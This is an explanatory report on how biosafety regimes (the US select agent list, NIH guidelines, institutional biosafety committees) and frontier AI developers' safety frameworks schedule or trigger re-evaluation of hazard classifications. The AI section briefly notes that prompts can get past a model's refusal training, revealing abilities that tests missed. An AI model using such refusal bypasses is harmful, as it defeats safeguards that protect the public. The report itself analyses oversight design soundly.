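# Scheduled and event-triggered re-evaluation of hazard classifications in biosafety and frontier AI

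## What starts a re-evaluation of a hazard classification?

A hazard classification assigns a pathogen, an experiment or an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a category that determines the safeguards it needs. Governments and research institutions have classified pathogens this way for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have published comparable schemes for their own products. In both fields, the thing classified can become more dangerous after it is classified, and someone then has to notice and re-evaluate it. Some rules set the date of the re-evaluation in advance. Others require it after a measured change, an event or a report, and many schemes combine the two approaches.

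### How the two fields classify

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues guidelines for laboratory work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH (2024) sorts agents into four risk groups by the harm they do to healthy adults. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist. Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually neither. Biosafety levels, also numbered one to four, describe containment: the working practices, the safety equipment and the building. An agent's risk group and biosafety level can differ, because an investigator starts from the risk group, considers what the experiment will do with the agent, and may then choose a higher or lower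 level. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". For many experiments, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews and approves a research institution's work with recombinant or hazardous biological material, must approve the result.

A separate federal list covers select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government regulates. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list every agent that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The Secretary must consider the effects of exposure, how contagious the agent is, how it spreads, and what drugs and vaccines exist. In a final rule, HHS (2012) created a stricter Tier 1 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties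 or for devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The current regulation, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, places the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and smallpox virus in Tier 1, and lists ricin and Lassa fever virus outside it.

AI developers mostly write and apply their own classifications. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capability. A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert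 to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) paired thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level Standards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists, for each threshold, the measures the company plans for itself and more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes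 recommendations and management decides. Unlike with the select agent list, then, the company that has to notice a rise in hazard is usually also the company that sells the product.

### Why a classification goes out of date

The most obvious trigger is a change in the organism or model itself. Organisms mutate, and laboratories alter them on purpose. NIH asks laboratories to consider higher containment for any strain known to be more hazardous than its parent, and warns that combining genetic sequences from several sources can produce an organism riskier than any of those sources. Developers likewise keep training models after the first assessment. OpenAI's framework explicitly covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if their capability rises unexpectedly.

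A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its files, because people learn to get more out of it. Drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, fine-tuning, tools or more computation at the time of use is called elicitation, and the methods for doing it improve. METR gives the example of a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests but that still has the ability to fulfil them. Somebody may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. Biology has a looser parallel. The select agent rules cover nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses, and this provision matters only because laboratories know how to turn that material into a virus.

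A change of use can also start a re-evaluation. Dengue viruses belong to Risk Group 2, and a laboratory may grow them in culture at Biosafety Level 2, but NIH recommends higher containment once the laboratory puts them into animals. For an AI model, the corresponding change might be releasing its weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone who has them can modify.

A hazard can also decrease. Risk groups depend partly on available treatment, so a good new vaccine could make an organism's classification too strict even if the organism hasn't changed. A late downgrade wastes money and slows research, but it doesn't leave people working with something dangerous behind safeguards meant for something milder, as a late upgrade does.

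### Five starting conditions

A scheduled review starts when a set period has passed, regardless of what has happened during it. An event trigger is a condition other than the date, written down in advance, that starts a re-evaluation when it is met. The condition may concern a proxy (a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the hazard), the object or its use directly, or the arrival of new evidence or an incident. An official with discretion can start a re-evaluation without any condition set in advance.

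In practice, evidence and incidents are not always easy to separate. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that these findings, a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and rapid progress in its own research had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

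| What starts the re-evaluation | Example for pathogens | Example for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The Secretary reviews the select agent list at least every two years under the U.S. Code | Microsoft screens its covered models at least every six months, as METR records |
| A change in a proxy | A project grows beyond 10 litres of culture, and under the NIH guidelines now needs the approval of an IBC | A model reaches four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements) of the last fully tested one, under the 2025 policy that Anthropic has since replaced |
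| A change in the object or its use | A laboratory restores the virulence of a weakened strain that had an exclusion from the rules in eCFR | OpenAI opens an existing model to fine-tuning, or releases its weights |
| New evidence or an incident | Information emerges that alters the safety case for an approved drug-resistance experiment, so NIH can no longer treat a new proposal as equivalent to it | Tests suggest that Astra may have reached the Critical cyber threshold, and OpenAI responds |
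| An official's discretion | The Secretary reviews the select agent list early, "as needed" in the words of the U.S. Code | The Responsible Scaling Officer orders a comprehensive assessment on personal judgement, again under the 2025 policy of Anthropic |

One rule can combine several of these triggers. Under its policy, Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate AI systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

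Proxies need some care because many can show that a hazard is present but not that it is absent. According to a notice from Stanford's environmental health and safety office, a laboratory may identify a virulent strain of the virus that causes Newcastle disease in birds by a pathogenicity index of 0.7 or greater in day-old chicks, or by a particular amino acid sequence in one of the virus's proteins. The sequence test is more convenient, but failing to find the sequence does not show that the virus is harmless. A proxy for AI capability can have the same weakness, and a rule that starts a review only when the proxy changes will then miss whatever the proxy does not register.

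### What starts a review, how deep it goes, and what changes the result

A trigger usually determines only that someone will review the classification, not how thorough the review will be or what finding would change the category.

Microsoft's framework requires a quick screening, called a leading indicator assessment, every six months. Only models that show frontier capabilities in the screening get a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. That rating informs decisions about safeguards and release. A model could therefore be screened every six months for years without ever getting the deeper assessment. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, allows an even shorter process. It presumes that its model is below the threshold if the model scores below an outside developer's model on the relevant public benchmarks and evaluators have found that outside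 model to be definitely below the threshold.

The standard for changing a classification matters just as much. A developer might upgrade a classification only when tests demonstrate the dangerous ability, or whenever tests fail to rule it out. OpenAI applied the second standard to Astra in August 2026. Anthropic's 2025 policy leaned the same way, since routine tests had to show that a model was far enough below the thresholds for existing safeguards to remain appropriate. Frequent reviews can catch less than rare ones if they use insensitive tests or require a high standard of proof.

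Some biosafety rules change a classification automatically, without a committee review. A weakened strain that has been excluded from the select agent regulation becomes subject to it if a laboratory does anything that restores or enhances the strain's virulence. For toxins, the trigger can be quantity. A principal investigator who controls no more than 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin can be exempt from most of the requirements, but must meet them above that amount. Automatic rules are quick to apply and leave little to dispute, but they only work if the rule-makers foresaw the change that matters. In the case of the strain, somebody must also notice that its virulence has increased.

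### Detection lag, processing lag and the backstop interval

After a hazard increases, two delays pass before its classification is corrected. The detection lag is the time it takes the body responsible for the classification to recognize the increase. The processing lag is the time from that recognition until the new classification takes effect. People rely on the wrong category throughout both delays.

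Processing can be slow even when everyone knows what is under discussion. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) describes a multi-year process, with proposals in 2020 and 2024, that removed five agents and moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. The departments published the final rules on 17 December 2024, effective 16 January 2025. OpenAI went from test results to a conclusion about Astra in days, but those days were only the last part of the detection lag. The lag began when the model acquired the ability, which may have been some time before anybody ran the tests.

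Suppose a laboratory classifies a weakened strain for Biosafety Level 2 in month 0, and the strain regains much of its virulence in month 4. Under a two-year schedule, reviewers discover this in month 24 and need three months to put the new classification into effect, so it applies from month 27. Under a triggered system, the laboratory must report any unexpected illness in its test animals. Animals fall ill in month 6, the laboratory reports it at once, and the committee recognises the cause. After the same three months of processing, the new classification applies from month 9.

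Suppose a company releases a model in month 0 and classifies it as below a cyber threshold. In month 1, outside programmers write software that lets the model complete attacks it had failed in the company's tests. With a six-month schedule, evaluators try the software in month 6 and find the ability. If changes of use trigger re-evaluation, the company has to re-test the model before adding a feature planned for month 3. Processing takes one month either way.

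| Invented case | System | Detection lag | Processing lag | Time in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | Review every 24 months | 20 months | 3 months | 23 months |
| Strain | Trigger: illness in test animals | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Model | Review every 6 months | 5 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| Model | Trigger: new feature | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |

The triggers look good here because the events they depend on happen in these cases. If the laboratory does no animal work, no animal falls ill and the strain keeps its old classification indefinitely. If the company adds no feature, the model also keeps its old classification, and a trigger based on training compute would not help, since nobody has trained the model any further. A triggered system can guard against this with a backstop interval, the longest time allowed between re-evaluations if no event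 trigger fires. With a backstop of 24 months for the strain and six months for the model, the worst result in these cases is the same as under scheduled re-evaluation.

Scheduled reviews limit the detection lag only if the reviewers detect the change in hazard. Suppose the hazard changes in month 1, but the evaluators miss it at the scheduled review in month 6 because they test the model with their old software. By the next review, in month 12, the detection lag will have grown from five months to eleven.

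## How does the US select agent list change, on schedule and between scheduled reviews?

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires HHS to review and republish the select agent list every two years. It gives the Secretary of Agriculture a parallel duty for agents that threaten animals and plants. The most recently completed review took almost five years from its first public notice to the date its changes took legal effect. While that review was under way, HHS separately added a class of laboratory-made coronaviruses to the list.

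### Who reviews the list, and by what criteria

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, reviews the agents that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), reviews those that threaten animals, plants or their products. The two agencies jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates 63 agents and toxins, according to its fact sheet. Both departments regulate "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and livestock. If one department drops an overlap agent, the other can keep it.

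CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), the proposed rule for the latest review, breaks the Act's broad criteria for HHS into 15 factors. Many describe the organism, such as its case fatality rate and its stability in the air. Others describe the people exposed to it, including their existing immunity and the burden an outbreak would put on hospitals. CDC also considers how easily somebody could produce the agent and how readily a laboratory could alter its genes. CDC can therefore find that an agent has become more hazardous even when the organism hasn't changed, because production methods improve and immunity fades.

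USDA can remove an agent from its list even if the agent is no less dangerous, because its criteria go beyond hazard. According to APHIS's agricultural final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), the Secretary of Agriculture must consider damage to the marketability of animal and plant products as well as disease. Since the 2018 Farm Bill, the Secretary must also consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off.

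CDC consults the Intragovernmental Select Agents and Toxins Technical Advisory Committee and invites other federal experts to answer its questions. APHIS has an agricultural counterpart to CDC's committee and convenes separate interagency working groups for plant, animal and overlap agents.

### From advance notice to final rule

A review becomes public when the agencies publish an advance notice, which asks for comments before they propose a rule. The advisers go through the comments. The agencies then publish a proposed rule, take comments again, and publish a final rule, which takes effect later.

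In the latest cycle, CDC and APHIS both published their advance notices on 17 March 2020. APHIS (2020) invited comments on the current list, and both agencies named specific agents they might remove. Of the 335 comments CDC received, 325 favoured removing at least one of three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock, wild animals and sometimes people. The dates of HHS's later steps come from its final rule, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), and the intervals are calculated from the dates.

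| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 17 March 2020 | – |
| Advisory committee's first meeting on the comments | 12 June 2020 | 87 |
| Its seventh and last meeting | 11 December 2020 | 182 |
| Proposed rule | 30 January 2024 | 1,145 |
| End of the second comment period | 1 April 2024 | 62 |
| Final rule | 17 December 2024 | 260 |
| Final rule takes effect | 16 January 2025 | 30 |

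The whole process took 1,766 days, and nearly two thirds of that time passed between the committee's last meeting and the proposed rule. That gap, rather than public consultation, made the review slow. The remaining steps took 621 days in total, so without the gap the review would have finished within two years.

CDC was responding to the COVID-19 pandemic for much of the gap, which may explain part of it. Another part may be that CDC proposed the list changes together with new rules on inactivating agents, treating liquid waste, training staff and reporting forgotten samples. After the second comment period, CDC split the package in two and finalised the list first to avoid unnecessary delay. In December 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program described the biosafety and security rules as still under deliberation. The list might have changed sooner if CDC had separated it from those rules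 in 2020.

### What the review changed

| Agent | Question in March 2020 | Proposal in January 2024 | Result in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brucella abortus*, *B. melitensis* and *B. suis* | Remove? | Remove | Removed |
| African horse sickness virus | Remove? | Remove | Removed |
| *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a plant pathogen | Remove? | Remove | Removed |
| *Coxiella burnetii*, *Rickettsia prowazekii*, Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus and the Pasteur strain of the anthrax bacterium | Remove? | Keep | Kept |
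| *Clostridium* species that produce botulinum neurotoxin | Remove? | Keep, but take out of Tier 1 | Kept in Tier 1 |
| Sin Nombre, Andes, Hantaan and Dobrava viruses (hantaviruses) | Add? | Do not add | Not added |
| Nipah virus | Raise to Tier 1? | Raise | Raised |
| Short, paralytic alpha conotoxins (from cone snails) | Change the unregulated amount? | Raise from 100 to 200 milligrams | Raised |

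In this review, the agencies added no agents to the list and moved only Nipah virus to a stricter category. Most of their changes relaxed controls. The case for removing *Brucella* was that people rarely die of brucellosis or pass it on, and that antibiotics treat it. Commenters also complained that select agent rules were delaying research on vaccines for cattle and bison. Delisting did not change the recommended containment for these bacteria, which is still Biosafety Level 3.

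One commenter objected to removing African horse sickness virus, which kills many of the horses it infects, because the arthropods that carry it live in the United States and no vaccine is available there. APHIS replied that lethality is not the Act's only criterion, that an attacker would struggle to spread a virus that needs a carrier, and that vaccines exist abroad. The select agent list therefore reflects the danger of deliberate misuse rather than danger in general, and a review can lower an agent's classification on those grounds alone.

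Nipah virus is the better test of whether scheduled reviews catch a hazard that deserves a stricter category. The virus kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of the people it infects and can spread from person to person. By March 2020 CDC had compared the threat with that from Ebola and Marburg viruses, both in Tier 1. The processing lag, counted from that comparison, was the full 1,766 days. The detection lag was probably longer, because HHS created Tier 1 in 2012 and nearly all the studies CDC cited for the upgrade had appeared by 2014. A complete review that ended in 2017 left Nipah virus out of Tier 1.

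The delay may have done little harm, because every institution registered to hold Nipah virus also held other Tier 1 agents and so already had the stricter security in place. HHS went ahead with the proposal even though nine of the ten people who commented opposed it, most of them because they saw no reason to treat Nipah virus differently from other Risk Group 4 pathogens.

HHS also kept one classification that it considered too strict. It agreed that the *Clostridium* bacteria do not meet the standard for Tier 1, since the organism itself does not normally cause disease. But their toxin does meet it, and if the bacteria had left Tier 1, laboratories that grow them would have had to work out which rules applied at each step of an experiment. HHS kept the bacteria in Tier 1 to avoid that confusion. An agent's tier can therefore depend on what is practical to enforce as well as on how hazardous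 reviewers think it is.

CDC had raised the possibility of listing hantaviruses because they kill many patients and seemed to infect at low doses. It decided against this because they rarely spread between people, the infectious dose for humans is probably higher than the advance notice had suggested, and the viruses are hard to grow in a laboratory. The last reason would no longer hold if somebody found a better way to grow them, but no rule obliges the agency to reopen the question before the next review.

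### What "biennial" means in practice

APHIS states in its final rule that the review was "initiated within 2 years of the completion of the previous biennial review". This is a claim about compliance with the Act, and it depends on what counts as initiating and completing a review.

A biennial review seems to end with the final rule, since APHIS (2024) said that it had completed its review when it announced that rule. HHS opened the previous cycle on 27 February 2015 with an advance notice in the Federal Register, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2015), and took comments until 28 April. It published a proposed rule in 2016 and a final rule in early 2017. The public part of that cycle therefore took about two years, which is much closer to what "biennial" suggests.

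The next advance notices came about three years after that final rule. If APHIS finished its half of the earlier cycle at around the same time as HHS, its statement can be true only if the new review began inside the government at least a year before the public heard of it. That is quite possible, and APHIS's docket number for the cycle, which begins with 2019, fits a start before the March 2020 notice. But an outsider cannot tell from the docket number whether the agency had begun reviewing any agents by then.

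On this reading of the duty, the two-year limit applies only to the wait between the end of one review and the start of the next, and the review itself may take any length of time. The last two HHS final rules came more than seven and a half years apart. Read literally, "review and republish at least biennially" would have required three lists between them. Officials may have reviewed the list in those years and found nothing to change. Even so, a limit only on when a review starts cannot serve as a backstop interval.

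Under APHIS's reading, the next review must start by the middle of December 2026. No advance notice seems to have appeared by early October. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) summarises a notice of 8 September about a form that laboratories would use to report unexpected discoveries of select agents. CDC had announced plans for the form in its January 2024 proposal, so this small part of the proposal was still unfinished more than two and a half years later. If the next review opens in December 2026 and takes as long as the last one, its changes will take effect in October 2031.

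### Listing without waiting for the review

Both departments can also revise the list sooner at their discretion. The Act does not specify what would make a revision necessary, and no measured property of a pathogen, type of experiment or number of cases obliges either department to act.

HHS added chimeric coronaviruses, which combine genetic material from more than one source, on 17 November 2021. Case Western Reserve University's *Category 1 Agents and Toxins* (2025) reproduces the entry, which covers viruses made by deliberately manipulating SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to include genetic material for the virulence factors of SARS-CoV, the related virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. Virulence factors are the features that help a microbe cause disease.

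Nobody could have built such a virus before scientists identified SARS-CoV-2 around the beginning of 2020, so detection and processing together took less than two years, even counting from when the hazard first became possible. If HHS had instead put the chimeras through the scheduled review, which was already open, and that review had taken as long as it actually did, the listing would have taken effect 1,156 days later.

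HHS gained this speed by changing the order of the steps. In the scheduled review, HHS took two rounds of comments and published its final rule before any change took effect. For the chimeras, the final rule explaining the basis for the listing appeared on 3 March 2023, 471 days after the listing itself. This order makes sense for an upgrade, because the safeguards apply while the listing is still being debated. If the agency turns out to be wrong, however, laboratories will have followed unnecessary safeguards, and they may have to wait a long time for a final answer. One commenter was still objecting to the entry in 2024, but HHS pointed to the 2023 rule and kept the entry.

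An agency can also change how the list applies without changing the list itself. In 2012 HHS excluded the West African clade, or genetic branch, of monkeypox virus from the regulations because it did not pose a severe threat. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, laboratories began finding monkeypox virus in patients' samples with tests that could not distinguish this clade from the one still regulated. The Federal Select Agent Program issued guidance requiring laboratories that did not know the clade to treat the material as a select agent. Such guidance settles a practical question quickly without changing the underlying judgement about the hazard.

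HHS used its discretion sparingly and left other questions for later review. Three commenters asked it to remove clade I monkeypox virus, the clade still regulated, partly because a vaccine and treatments exist. HHS said it would consider their comments at the next biennial review, along with data from current outbreaks. Another commenter asked why the list omits H2N2 influenza, which caused the 1957 pandemic, given that government scientists had published a warning that it would most likely cause another. HHS made no change and referred to the ongoing review process. In response to questions about synthetic biology, HHS agreed that newer technologies are making it easier to create dangerous agents from genetic material and promised to examine the risk further.

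Delaying the decision on mpox is fairly safe because the request was to loosen the rules, but delay is riskier for H2N2. Its hazard may be growing even though the virus stored in freezers is unchanged, because the people who caught it in the 1950s, and who may still have some immunity, are dying. No particular event will mark the point at which the hazard justifies a listing. A discretionary power works best on sudden developments that experts are already watching, as it did with the chimeras. When a hazard changes slowly, officials can justify waiting for the next scheduled review.

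### Can a list of names register a gain in function?

A laboratory can make a microbe more transmissible or more lethal, which biologists call a gain of function, without giving it a new name. One objection to regulating named agents is that an unlisted microbe can gain a dangerous ability and remain unlisted. A commenter on the 2024 proposal objected more broadly that a list no longer suits a world of unknown, engineered and accidental hazards. The commenter wrote that the program should move to tiers based on risk and give more attention to transmissibility.

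HHS replied that it already considers transmissibility, because the Act makes contagiousness a criterion. It added that the Act requires a list, so the agency cannot abandon it, though it may consider further tiers at the next review. The second answer is legally correct, but it does not address the commenter's objection that a list works badly.

A stronger reply is that several entries do more than name a natural species. The chimera entry describes a manipulation and its product. Another covers the 1918 influenza virus, which no laboratory could hold until scientists reconstructed it. The 2024 rule replaced Ebola virus with the genus *Ebolavirus*, so the regulations cover any virus that taxonomists place in the genus, including species not yet discovered. The regulations also cover certain nucleic acids and excluded strains that regain their virulence. Laboratories need federal approval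 to conduct certain "restricted experiments" with select agents or to possess the results.

These provisions answer much of the objection for listed agents but less of it for others, because nearly all the provisions start from an organism that someone has already judged dangerous. For example, the chimera entry covers SARS-CoV-2 with virulence factors from SARS-CoV, but not SARS-CoV-2 that a laboratory has made more dangerous in some other way. HHS could add an entry for that, but only after foreseeing the possibility or learning that someone had tried it.

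The federal government has since moved away from lists in the neighbouring area of high-risk research. In July 2026 it released a policy that Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes as focusing on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". Researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must identify the riskiest projects before the government funds them. The policy can therefore cover an organism that no list mentions, but it depends on the people closest to a project recognising what it might produce. With a list, a laboratory manager or inspector can compare the label on a vial with an entry in the regulations. The policy governs research, and the government still has a statutory duty to keep a select agent list.

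Even comparing labels with the list can be difficult. Since the regulations began in 2003, laboratories have reported at least 100 discoveries of select agents they were not registered to hold, according to CDC. Many of the samples had belonged to staff who had left, and some carried obsolete names. Names also change while the list is in force, and each review so far has included corrections to them. In the latest review, HHS renamed the excluded South American form of eastern equine encephalitis virus as Madariaga virus after two commenters asked whether it would still be excluded. A new footnote refers readers to the program's website for current virus names, so fewer corrections should have to wait for a rule.

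### Entries that nobody had complained about

The main advantage of scheduled review is that it happens even if nobody raises a concern. CDC evaluated each agent and toxin on its part of the list against its factors, and APHIS describes a working group that evaluated all potential animal and plant agents. The plant pathogen *Peronosclerospora philippinensis* shows the benefit. Hundreds of people wrote to the agencies about *Brucella*, but only one comment on APHIS's 2024 proposal specifically addressed *P. philippinensis*. That commenter agreed that it is hard to grow and unlikely to yield a dangerous agent. No outbreak or experiment would have drawn attention to it, so without a scheduled review it could have stayed on the list indefinitely.

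Agents that have become less worrying are especially likely to need this kind of attention. An accident or an alarming experiment may prompt officials to raise a classification, but there is seldom a similar event when a hazard declines. One commenter observed that the United States made *B. suis* one of its first biological weapons in the 1950s, and that scientists have since identified many pathogens that are more potent. That change took some 70 years and had no obvious date.

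A review of every entry can also detect a gradual increase in hazard. CDC had considered removing conotoxins from the list. A commenter in the previous cycle argued that a chemist could make ten grams without much difficulty, and CDC kept conotoxins on the list because it agreed that modern technology has made them easier to synthesise. It then doubled the amount that a laboratory may hold without regulation, because government models of possible attacks showed that the lethal doses of conotoxins were comparable to those of toxins with much higher limits.

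The proposed rule explains the agencies' judgements only for entries that were candidates for a change, so it is unclear how closely they review the rest. The list that HHS regulates alone has 36 entries, according to a copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026, and assessing each against 15 factors takes 540 judgements. The default also favours leaving the list as it is. One commenter asked CDC to remove diacetoxyscirpenol, another toxin, but gave no reason, and CDC kept it because nobody had given one.

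Reviewers also make mistakes, and a long review cycle can leave them uncorrected for years. APHIS accidentally left Nipah virus out of its January 2024 proposal, but it caught the error within the same cycle and added the Tier 1 designation in the final rule so that the two departments' lists would agree. CDC accidentally left the conotoxin limit out of its 2016 proposal, and laboratories had to wait until January 2025 for the correction.

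## When do institutional biosafety committees look at approved work again?

In the United States, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reconsiders an approved project when the approval comes up for renewal or when somebody reports a change. NIH currently sets no renewal period, but in August 2026 it proposed a maximum of three years. Because IBCs classify individual projects rather than organisms, they are well placed to catch a laboratory putting a familiar microbe to a new and more dangerous use. That can happen within a week, while the select agent list changes every few years at most.

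### How a committee approves a project

Most experiments that alter a disease-causing agent cannot begin until the committee approves a registration document, which the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, must file. NIH requires the document to give the source of the DNA, the sequences to be inserted, the host and the vector (the carrier that delivers the sequences), any foreign protein the laboratory will try to produce, and the proposed containment.

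A laboratory that puts new genetic material into a Risk Group 2 agent will usually work at Biosafety Level 2, and one that uses a Risk Group 3 agent will usually work at Level 3. Work with Risk Group 4 agents must be done at Level 4. NIH makes a few decisions itself. Its director must approve the deliberate transfer of a drug-resistance trait to a microbe not known to acquire it naturally, if the transfer could make a disease harder to control, and the public has at least 15 days to comment first. Some experiments, by contrast, can start as soon as the investigator notifies the committee.

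Approving an experiment involves predicting how hazardous its product will be. NIH warns committees to take special care over experiments that are likely to make a viral vector more harmful or extend its host range, and to consider raising containment by at least one level. But NIH's list of contents for the registration document does not include how virulent or transmissible the investigator expects the product to be. Switching to a different host would clearly make the document out of date, but every entry may still be correct if the registered virus turns out to be deadlier than expected in the registered host.

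Lowering containment takes more steps than raising it. A committee currently needs NIH's approval to lower the level for any project (NIH, 2026). NIH's proposed rules would let committees decide alone for Risk Group 2 agents, and for Risk Group 3 and 4 work that NIH had already allowed at a lower level. Committees could still require more containment than NIH does, so a committee that discovers it has underestimated a hazard can act on its own authority.

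### Renewal

The NIH Guidelines make committees responsible for "periodically reviewing" research at their institutions to ensure it complies with the rules, but give no interval. Wright State University's *IBC Guidelines* describe the committee's duty in almost the same words. NIH doesn't require a minimum number of meetings either. Its *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* advise committees to meet as often as the number of projects, their risks and the need for continuing oversight require.

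Universities fill the gap with their own rules. Texas Woman's University (TWU) requires every laboratory with recombinant DNA or hazardous biological agents to register with the committee by 1 October each year. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) gives each approval an expiry date and requires a continuing review form by then. If the form is late, the approval expires and all research must stop until the committee approves it again. The committee can also review a project more often. The University of Louisville's manual (2024) lists annual reports separately from continuing reviews, and also lists reviews of amendments.

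An approval that expires is a much stronger safeguard against late review than the statutory duty to review the select agent list, because the person who causes the delay also bears the consequences. An investigator at Nebraska who is late to renew has to stop the research, whereas the old list stays in force when HHS is late with its review.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a federal policy under which committees could approve a project for no more than three years. The investigator would then have to submit a new registration for a new review. If a rise in hazard is equally likely at any point in the three years, and the committee detects it at renewal, it would go undetected for 18 months on average and three years at most. Annual renewal would cut these to six months and one year.

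Committees would also keep their duty to review approved research periodically, although they could delegate it to a biosafety officer. This narrower review checks whether the laboratory is following the conditions of its approval, and a laboratory can comply fully with conditions that have become too lax. Only the new registration clearly obliges the committee to reassess the hazard from the beginning. NIH would separately approve each institution's written assurance of compliance for up to four years, but that renewal concerns the institution's procedures, not its individual projects.

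### Events that reopen an approval early

Between renewals, a committee depends on reports, and the investigator is responsible for most of them under both the current NIH Guidelines and the draft.

| Event | Who must notice it | Whom they must tell now, and when | Whom they would tell under the draft, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planned change to the project | The investigator | The IBC, before making the change | The IBC or its delegate, before making any change that could affect the biosafety assessment |
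| A new agent or host | The investigator | The IBC, before starting, and also NIH for some experiments | The IBC, before starting, and also NIH if the agent is new, emerging or from animals and has no recommended containment |
| An accident | Laboratory staff and the investigator | The IBC and NIH, immediately after the more serious exposures; NIH within 30 days for other significant accidents and illnesses | NIH within 24 hours for serious incidents, with a full report within 30 days; only the institution for lesser ones |
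| An unexpected rise in virulence or transmissibility | The investigator | The IBC and NIH, as new information bearing on the Guidelines, with no specific deadline | The IBC, if it leads to a change that may alter the risk assessment; the list of reportable incidents has no entry for it |

Planned changes are the easiest to control because the committee sees them before they happen, but the wait for review can be long. On its *Review, Approval and Training* page, Virginia Tech asks investigators to file amendments at least three weeks before a committee meeting, and the committee generally meets on the second Tuesday of the month. An investigator who files on the deadline waits 21 days for a meeting, while one who files a day late may wait 55. The wait delays the research but exposes nobody to the new hazard, provided the investigator actually waits. It also gives investigators a reason to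 describe their projects broadly at the start, so that later changes don't need an amendment. NIH's draft would shorten the wait by letting one member or a small group approve minor amendments.

The rules for reporting accidents depend on how dangerous the work was already thought to be. Staff must immediately report an overt exposure in a Level 2 laboratory, and at Levels 3 and 4 they must also report a potential one, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The draft would narrow the duty at Level 2. For example, if an infected mouse scratched a researcher who needed only first aid, the institution would handle the report internally. It would have to notify NIH only if the researcher might have caught an infection or needed treatment specific to the agent, or if the incident met another reporting condition. This seems reasonable, because most scratches provide no new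 information about a microbe. An illness more severe than the classification predicts would be evidence that the classification is wrong, and it would still have to be reported to NIH within 24 hours.

Unexpected results are harder to handle than planned changes. A committee can withhold permission for a planned change until it has assessed the hazard, but by the time it learns of an unexpected result, the more dangerous organism is already in the laboratory. NIH's current rules and its draft give their vaguest instructions for unexpected results. The draft requires investigators to submit "subsequent changes that may alter the biorisk assessment", but it isn't clear that a surprising measurement counts as one if the plan hasn't changed.

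### The Boston University chimera

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a virus they had made by replacing the spike of a SARS-CoV-2 strain from early 2020 with the spike of the Omicron BA.1 variant. The spike is the protein the virus uses to enter cells, and they wanted to know whether the changes in it explained why Omicron caused milder disease. In mice engineered to carry the human receptor for the virus, the early strain killed every animal, the combined virus killed 80 percent, and Omicron killed none. The combined virus also largely escaped the antibodies of vaccinated people, as Omicron does.

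The university said that its IBC, which includes members of the local community, and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research. The researchers worked at Biosafety Level 3. The dispute involved the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH whose grants the preprint acknowledged. A NIAID official told the news outlet STAT that the team's grant applications had not described this experiment and that its progress reports had not made clear that its work might enhance a pathogen of pandemic potential. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, that NIAID's money had only helped to develop tools and platforms, and that the work was not gain of function because the chimera was less lethal than the early strain.

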